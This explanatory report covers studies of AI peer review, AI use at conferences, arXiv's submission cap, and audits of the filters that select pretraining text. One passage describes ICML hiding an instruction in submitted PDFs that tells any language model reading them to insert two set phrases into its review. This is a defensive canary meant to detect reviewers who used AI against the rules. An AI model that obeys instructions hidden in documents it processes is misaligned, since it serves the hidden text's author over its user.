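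*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most one-sided result. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' anonymised drafts before journal submission. The experts read the whole manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. King and Worthington used all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews because ten manuscripts received two.

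Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had instructions written for it and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of human and AI reviews in both orders, so that no model judged a review by a model from its own developer. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

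Claude's tuned review won in 132 of 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, including methods, framing and sources. King and Worthington report that it ranked the AI review higher in at least 87% of pairs in every area.

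*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former editors of major journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair. They preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 comparisons. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked the AI review at least that often only about three times in 100,000. But three editors are a small sample, and they had not read the manuscripts.

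A win rate near 100% means the judge consistently preferred the AI reviews, but it doesn't measure how much better they were. Suppose AI reviews score one point higher on average on a ten-point scale, and the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of half a point. The AI review will win about 98% of pairs, although a one-point gap may matter little to an author.

### Style, length and accuracy

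An AI judge might simply prefer AI writing or longer reviews. King and Worthington tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and by comparing only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests and that none of them cited a fabricated source.

Fluent reviews can still be wrong, so King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes, 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%). These AI reviews came from the matched condition, so web searches can't explain their accuracy. In another check, GPT-5.5 was given the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

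The accuracy check counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. This catches a reviewer who misreads a table but will usually miss one who demands something specialists consider unnecessary, because the manuscript is unlikely to contain evidence that the demand is unnecessary.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) summarises other objections from critics. Nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, a language model came up with the areas for comparing reviews, and the former editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The focus on quantitative work limits how far the result extends to, say, history or ethnography. The use of a model to choose the areas matters most for the results in individual areas, since it might choose ones in which models do well. The editors' possible lack of expertise is the most serious problem, because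 someone who doesn't know a field can't easily tell a penetrating criticism from one that is merely plausible. Erz nevertheless considers language models excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. A thorough review might improve a paper, or it might make so many sensible suggestions that the author overlooks the one essential change. To find out, researchers could randomly assign authors human or AI reviews and have experts compare the revised papers.

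They also did not measure what would happen if every journal switched to AI reviews. They suggest that journals require authors to submit an AI review, produced with the journal's official instructions, and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Authors could then revise until that one reviewer produced no more criticisms. A journal might get cleaner manuscripts, but Liu and colleagues' model of authors who write for a predictable reviewer would apply directly. An experiment that compares reviews one pair at a time can't detect that effect.

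### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked specialists to judge each criticism separately. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. They spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, an average of more than four hours per set. The human criticisms came from the journals' own first-round reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the manuscripts as they stood before review. The models could open supplementary files and code and search the web, except the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

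For each criticism, the scientist first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, received the top significance score and had enough evidence.

For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The specialist agreed that the details were missing, so the criticism passed the first step. But physicists at the European laboratory CERN normally keep such details internal, so the specialist called the comment irrelevant to this paper, and it failed the second step.

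For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst of up to three human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

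The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant; the other two models scored about the same as the top-rated human.

The last column shows a share rather than a count. Human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms as the AI reviewers because the AI reviewers were limited to five per paper. Across all the ratings, the top-rated humans made 544 fully positive criticisms and GPT-5.2 made 259. An author who wants to hear about every important problem might therefore prefer the human review. This may be why the scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review at least as good as the best human one in only 48.6% of cases.

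A later test suggests that the limit of five criticisms did not inflate the AI's ratings by making it pick its strongest points. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms, it made about seven, and the fully positive share stayed around 95%. However, another language model did the rating in that test.

Two weaknesses in the design make GPT-5.2's lead less certain. First, significance was the hardest to rate. Two scientists rating the same criticisms agreed on it only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness. Second, the comparison was probably not blind, because the scientists had to say which AI reviewers matched the human ones, and the AI criticisms had a recognisable format, with a claim followed by quotations. That format may also have raised the AI's scores for evidence.

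### Do AI reviewers repeat each other?

Baumann and colleagues measured how similar conference reviews were in wording and topic, while Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms. Kim's team paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and had GPT-5.4 decide whether the two made the same point about the same part of the paper. They did in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two people.

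Part of this gap comes from review length, because overlap is measured as a share of all possible pairs of criticisms. The AI reviews in the study averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine. Two shared criticisms give an overlap of 12.5% between reviews of four criticisms, which form 16 pairs, but only 2.5% between reviews of nine, which form 81. The 21% overlap between AI reviews therefore means three or four matches, which is most of a review, while the 3% between human reviews means two or three out of nine. The AI reviewers still repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did, but less than the sevenfold gap suggests.

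An editor who replaced one human reviewer with one AI reviewer would lose little variety. An AI reviewer raised 27% of a given person's criticisms, and a second person raised 26%. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human criticisms, even though they criticised 83% of the parts of the papers that people criticised. So an editor who relied only on AI would miss about half of the human criticisms.

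Of the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, nearly the same as the 84% for criticisms that a person had also made. This is another reason to pair a person with an AI reviewer instead of using two AI reviewers.

### What the specialists complained about

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' written comments into 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers and six strengths. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what a field regards as normal, as in the CERN case. Another 46 comments were about excessive or irrelevant demands. In 37, the scientist said the paper contained something the AI had called missing. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for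 it. Kim and colleagues say such mistakes happen because the models lose track of material spread over long papers and several files.

The strengths mostly involved work that people find tedious. The scientists praised the AI's checks of statistics and methods in 45 comments and its reading of the authors' code in 28. One specialist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted that they don't do this regularly because it takes so long.

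### Two journals, opposite results

Two other comparisons from 2026 used ordinary journal reviews. In one, Rajakumar and three colleagues compared human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* with ChatGPT's. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

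Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the opposite at a cardiology journal. They collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini write 41 more reviews. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format, removing features that might identify the AI, such as numbered lists. Two editors who did not know the source then scored each review on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews led most clearly in balance and precision, and the two groups scored about the same on politeness.

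### Why the results differ

Newer models probably account for some of the difference, but not all of it. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports that *BMJ* researchers tested models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and an editor still rated AI reviews well above human ones for identifying strengths and weaknesses. That preliminary result covers only five manuscripts. Newer models also did no better on a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 out of 100 and Opus 4.5 scored 50.9, while GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. However, half of the score depends on raising the same points as human reviewers, so a model gains little in that half by finding problems that people missed.

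The quality of the human reviewers explains less of AI's results than one might expect. The cardiology researchers deliberately included weak human reviews because editors receive those too, and this made it easier for AI to compare well. But AI did best against rapidPeer's experts, who were carefully chosen and paid.

Kim and colleagues did set a harder test by comparing GPT-5.2 with the best of up to three reviewers. It matched or beat the best reviewer in 48.6% of cases and the worst in 73.4%, so its rate against a randomly picked reviewer should fall between the two. That range is still well below the 87% of judgments in which King and Worthington's editors preferred the AI review.

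The choice of judges probably explains much of the rest. Claude's criticism of the air-quality paper would have convinced an editor who had not read the paper, since climate models do have that bias, but a specialist with the paper open could see that the criticism was wrong. But judges who know the papers don't always favour human reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that authors and committee members at the AAAI-26 conference rated AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. AI seems to do best when the judge is looking for technical faults or a thorough, well-organised report, and worse when a specialist asks whether each criticism matters in that field.

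### A better report or a better decision

All these ratings are of the review itself, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Unusually, the cardiology study also compared reviewers' recommendations with the journal's decisions. The AI reviews scored higher, but their recommendations matched the decision about as often as those in human reviews (68.3% versus 67.5%), where guessing would have matched half the time.

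Even this doesn't show who judged the papers better. As at ICLR, the human reviews probably influenced the decisions, which would favour the humans. But the AI tools could search the web, and all 40 papers were eventually published somewhere, so the tools may have found some in print.

Other comparisons show that a model's verdict can be badly wrong. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. The more recent models that Hamroun tested differed so much in severity that an editor who followed their recommendations would accept different papers depending on the model, even if all their comments were useful to authors.

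Reviewers need to judge how much each fault matters before they can recommend a decision, and poor judgment of this kind was the weakness that specialists in Kim and colleagues' study most often found in the AI. An author can ignore an exaggerated complaint in a report, but can't ignore a rejection based on it.

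## AI review in use at conferences and preprint servers

Conferences that have used AI in peer review have mostly not let it decide which papers to accept. Organisers have used it to write an extra review for each paper or to coach human reviewers, and some conferences let reviewers use it for limited tasks. Two conferences ran randomised experiments, which can show what AI changed as well as whether people liked it.

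### An AI review for every paper

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to assess them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI.

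The system first converted each PDF to text, because early tests showed that the model misread equations and tables in the PDF alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages:

- whether the evidence supported the paper's main story
- whether the presentation was clear
- whether the experiments were adequate
- whether the mathematics and algorithms were correct
- how significant the work was compared with earlier research

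GPT-5 could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. For that search, it was instructed to disregard preprints and other work that had not been peer reviewed, so it still relied on human gatekeepers to decide which earlier research it could consider. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues used a newer model to insert 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single request for a review.

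| What the planted error affected | Errors | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The significance stage caught 53% of the errors of that kind, but some of the errors it caught were left out of the final review. The overall rate may understate how useful the system is, because some of the planted errors were trivial. Two people checked 35 of the planted errors and agreed that only 22 were ones a reviewer should raise. The test did not measure false alarms.

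The organisers also surveyed authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, they rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

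These ratings are weaker evidence than the blind comparisons, because respondents volunteered and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the gap between the overall averages partly reflects differences between authors and committee members. Authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because only the human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected.

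Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group for testing whether the reviews changed any decisions. Among committee members, 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 56% said it had not. Nearly half thought it had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and about as many thought it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

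### Coaching the reviewers

At ICLR 2025, AI commented on the reviews rather than the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system of five language models that checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore.

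The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews either needed no improvement, according to the system, or had feedback that failed an automatic quality check. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Since some reviewers would have revised anyway, the feedback prompted a revision in roughly one case in six.

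In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system flagged that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. In another, the reviewer copied the system's suggested questions into the review word for word. If many reviewers do this, their reviews will start to share the AI's questions.

Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these pairs from cases where reviewers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the typical gain was probably smaller. The raters also judged clarity and detail, not whether the criticisms were right. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference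 that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that AI can make reviews more specific for about 50 cents each, but it is no evidence that the conference chose better papers. The system had instructions not to suggest new criticisms, so it could not alert a reviewer to a serious error they had overlooked.

### Allowing or banning AI at ICML

ICML tested two rules for reviewers' use of language models at its 2026 meeting. The conservative rule banned them from every stage of reviewing. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML's *LLM Policy* presents the two rules as a compromise between accepting how reviewers already work and respecting authors who don't want their papers fed to a language model. For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the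 ban.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports two experiments on the remaining papers. In the first, the organisers randomly chose 10% of the papers whose authors allowed AI and moved them to the conservative rule.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
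| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews an AI detector classed as human-written | 59% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned one of the two rules to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, then compared reviews of the same paper. On the 940 papers with reviews under both rules, the average scores differed by only 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive rule were again slightly longer. Area chairs in the first experiment rated reviews under the permissive rule slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. Area chairs in the second experiment did not rate them higher.

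The experiments measured the effect of the rules, which is smaller than the effect AI use would have had if everyone had obeyed them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one prohibited use. Many blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. The papers in the right-hand column could also have had some reviewers under the ban. Even so, the detector results suggest that the rules changed how much reviewers used AI, but the decisions stayed almost the same.

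Among reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time and the same share said it improved their reviews, but the area chairs' ratings show little improvement. The time saved may matter more to a conference short of reviewers, but nobody measured it directly.

### Do AI-assisted reviews help weak papers get in?

An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), suggested that AI use by reviewers does affect decisions. It used a detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews at ICLR 2024 were written with AI assistance. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review's score was higher 53.4% of the time.

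To estimate the effect on acceptance, the study paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. Apart from the AI-assisted review and one human review of the other paper, the two papers' scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted review could be paired with a paper on a similar topic with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

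This method controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time or know little about a topic may be more likely both to use AI and to score generously, in which case their scores would have been generous without AI too.

The ICML experiment avoids this problem because the organisers assigned the rules at random. Papers had nearly four reviews each, and the detector results imply the permissive rule added about 0.8 AI-assisted reviews per paper. If each one raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, the acceptance rate under that rule should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was half a point lower, with a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points. That counts against a large effect at ICML, although the calculation relies on an imperfect detector and a sample of a few hundred reviews. The ICLR result may still be correct for the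 weaker models that reviewers had in late 2023.

### Rules that are hard to enforce

Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use AI. The computer-vision conference CVPR bans it, while the human-computer interaction conference CHI allows it only for help with language. In 2025, NeurIPS let reviewers use it for help with language and to understand concepts. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. It rejects papers that make extensive use of the models without disclosing it.

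A rule that lets reviewers use AI for polishing but not for drafting is particularly hard to enforce, because detectors often classify AI-polished human reviews as AI-written. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, used at ICML. The organisers hid an instruction in each PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at 1 in 10,000.

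The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and someone checked each case by hand. 398 of them were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

ICML rejected these papers, regardless of their quality, because of how someone had reviewed other people's work. If they were typical submissions, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. Readers lost or had to wait for some sound research, and co-authors who had broken no rule lost a publication. The organisers defended the penalty as a way to protect trust, and it may deter others. But the trap mainly caught careless reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to evade. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the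 ban, far less than the reviewers' own admissions would suggest.

Conferences are now testing ways to provide AI openly for peer review. NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is showing AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have responded to the human reviews. The journal *TMLR* is introducing an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound. Of these trials, the one at *TMLR* is closest to what AI does best, because the AI does not judge whether a paper is important.

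### Two papers a month

The preprint server arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work, has volunteer moderators but no peer review. Its monthly submissions took eight years to roughly double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and two more years to roughly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

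On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides how authors may use AI. Avasthi (2026) says rejected submissions count towards the limit, and objects that moderators' available hours now determine how much science enters the record.

The limit caps submissions per person, regardless of what the papers contain. A researcher with three sound papers has to hold one back, while a thousand people with one worthless paper each can all submit. The limit could still raise the share of sound papers if the most prolific submitters produce the worst ones, but arXiv's figures don't show whether they do. As the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can easily avoid it by taking turns.

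Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate barely changed. One month is too short to tell whether the author cap slowed the growth, which had averaged about 3% a month over the previous two years, but the cap clearly did not return the moderators' workload to its earlier level.

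Other rules depend more on content. To discourage "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, ICML requires authors who submit related papers to cite and discuss each one in the others, so that reviewers can see how much is new. In 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. According to The Decoder, arXiv lacks the resources for thorough quality checks and now relies more on outside peer review.

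Heesen and Bright propose publishing papers first and reviewing them later, and they cite fields that rely on online posting as evidence that this can work. But the largest preprint server now limits what people can post and relies on journals and conferences to filter some of it, which is a problem for their proposal. The proposal could still work, but it would need a way to handle far more papers than volunteers can read.

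AI could help with moderation. At AAAI's cost of under a dollar per paper, reviewing everything arXiv received in September would have cost at most about $40,000. But the AAAI system wrote comments for people to consider, while a moderator needs a decision to accept or reject. Language models' decisions are much less reliable than their comments.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In one part of mathematics, machines now do almost all of the error checking. An author, human or AI, writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. A working proof checker catches every invalid step, whereas a human referee may skip a step that looks routine, and AAAI's AI reviewer missed about a quarter of the planted correctness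 errors.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means. If a definition is too loose, a valid proof may establish something much weaker than the theorem in the title. For example, a proof that a certain kind of physical theory exists would be of little interest if the definition also allowed theories in which particles never interact. Experts have to read the definitions and the formal statement carefully, but these are far shorter than a full proof.

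On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

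A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) records the committee's objection that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker could not have raised this objection, because who thought of a step does not affect whether it is valid. The committee members could raise it because they knew the earlier work.

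## Audits of the filters that select AI training text

Authors who submit a paper to a conference or to arXiv know that it will be judged, and they are told the result. Web authors don't submit their pages to the filters that select pretraining data, so auditors can't ask them whether their pages were kept. Instead, auditors run pages of known origin through a filter and see which ones it keeps, or they train models on the filtered text and test the models.

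### One page's route into a dataset

FineWeb, an open dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, is unusually well documented. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built it from 96 snapshots of the web made by the non-profit Common Crawl. The April 2024 snapshot contains 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's longer report on the project.

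A pipeline that selects training text from the web might first compare each page's address with a blocklist of adult sites. It then extracts the text, leaving out menus and other clutter. A language classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline discards the page if the score is below 0.65. Simple rules remove pages with faults such as heavy repetition.

The next step removes duplicates by comparing overlapping runs of five words. The program is designed to catch pages that are at least 75% similar. If two pages have similarity *s*, it matches them with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% when *s* is 0.7 and 92% when it is 0.8. It keeps one randomly chosen page from each group of duplicates.

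Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once. This left only a tenth of one 2013 snapshot, and to their surprise, a model trained on the pages they kept did worse than one trained on the pages they removed. The kept pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages worth reading probably tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so pages that appeared only once were more likely to be poor. The developers then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

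Other rules remove pages based on the layout of their text, for example if no more than 12% of a page's lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% are shorter than 30 characters. They catch pages that consist mostly of buttons and menu items, but they could also remove a poem with short lines.

Developers use tokens to measure the text that remains after filtering. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word.

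| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| After the blocklist, text extraction, language check and first rules | 36 trillion |
| After removing duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| After further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| After the quality classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

The last step keeps only pages with educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B model score 460,000 sample pages from 0 to 5, adding points as a page met successive criteria. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so it would not favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts.

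Scoring all of FineWeb with such a large model would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small model to predict Llama's scores. They used 410,000 of the sample pages for training and the other 50,000 for testing. They then kept every page that the small model scored 3 or higher after rounding, which removed about 92% of FineWeb. Hugging Face also released a version with a cutoff of 2, which contains 5.4 trillion tokens.

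The small model's F1 score on the test pages was 82%. F1 combines the share of selected pages that were suitable with the share of suitable pages that the model found. But suitability was based on Llama's scores, so the figure shows how closely the small model matched Llama. Nobody compared either model with human readers at this stage.

The small model scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours of processor time, or about 2.5 billion tokens an hour. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on one manuscript. As Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) note in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, the small model can take in only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so it cannot assess a long article as a whole. It also cannot look anything up.

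### What counts as success

Hugging Face calls text "lower quality" if it lowers the performance of a model trained on it. To measure this, Penedo and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data and gave them the same tests. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Performance fell slightly on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday description continues.

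As an experiment, this is better than most of the evidence about human editors, because a developer can train the same model on both versions of a dataset, while nobody can run the same journal with and without its reviewers. Its weakness is the outcome measure. The developers asked for school-level text, and the larger gain came on school science questions. The test also doesn't measure whether individual pages are true, and a clear explanation with a wrong date might well raise a model's score.

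An early audit suggests that such filters can fail to distinguish accurate from inaccurate sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which learned to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, so by the earlier formula the filter would barely have changed the share of articles from reliable outlets. However, the ratings applied to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories. The GPT-3 filter is also cruder than current ones, so it would be worth repeating the test on FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

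Some developers now label pages for correctness. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) used a set of labels that includes "technical correctness", which covers both facts and syntax. Training on pages labelled highly correct improved models, particularly at coding. But a small language model assigned the label from the page alone, which is closer to a first impression than to fact-checking. The researchers also did not include correctness among the five properties they combined in their final filters.

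### What the classifiers select

Many developers give a classifier a small collection of text they consider good so that it will pick similar pages from the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the classifier does not quite do this.

Suppose a kind of page has frequency *h* in the good collection and *w* on the web. An ideal classifier gives it the score *h*/(*h* + *w*). A kind that makes up 2% of the collection and 1% of the web scores 0.67, while a kind that makes up 0.4% of the collection and 0.1% of the web scores 0.8. The second kind ranks higher, though it is five times rarer in the collection that the developer chose as the standard. A page's score therefore depends partly on how rare its kind is on the web.

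Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections of pages. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to science questions. But with most of the reference collections, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text, in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers also built a reference collection large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this collection answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on pages the classifier had selected using the collection as its reference.

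Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether the score measures quality in general. If it does, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict even low-scoring text better than a model trained on low-scoring text. This mostly held when they made bad text by shuffling the words of ordinary documents, but not when they used the classifier's scores. They concluded that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages at scale, and that developers should not expect it to find a small subset of exceptionally good ones.

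That makes the classifier more like an editor who clears out hopeless submissions than one who can rank the good ones. The largest models in the study had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so bigger models might benefit differently. The finding may also apply only in part to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from Llama's scores instead of a reference collection.

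A page's subject and style both affect its score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and found that the usual cutoffs strongly over-represent some subjects, with science among the highest scorers. Penedo and colleagues had already noticed that the classifier favoured education and history and reduced the amount of business, entertainment and travel content.

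Part of the problem is the labels the small model learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students score each of 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower than Llama's on average. The researchers had picked pages on which the classifier was especially unstable, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. If Llama's scores were too high by the same amount on every page, it would hardly matter, because the developers chose the cutoff by trying several and testing the resulting models. Uneven errors would do more harm, because they would let some kinds of page in ahead of better ones.

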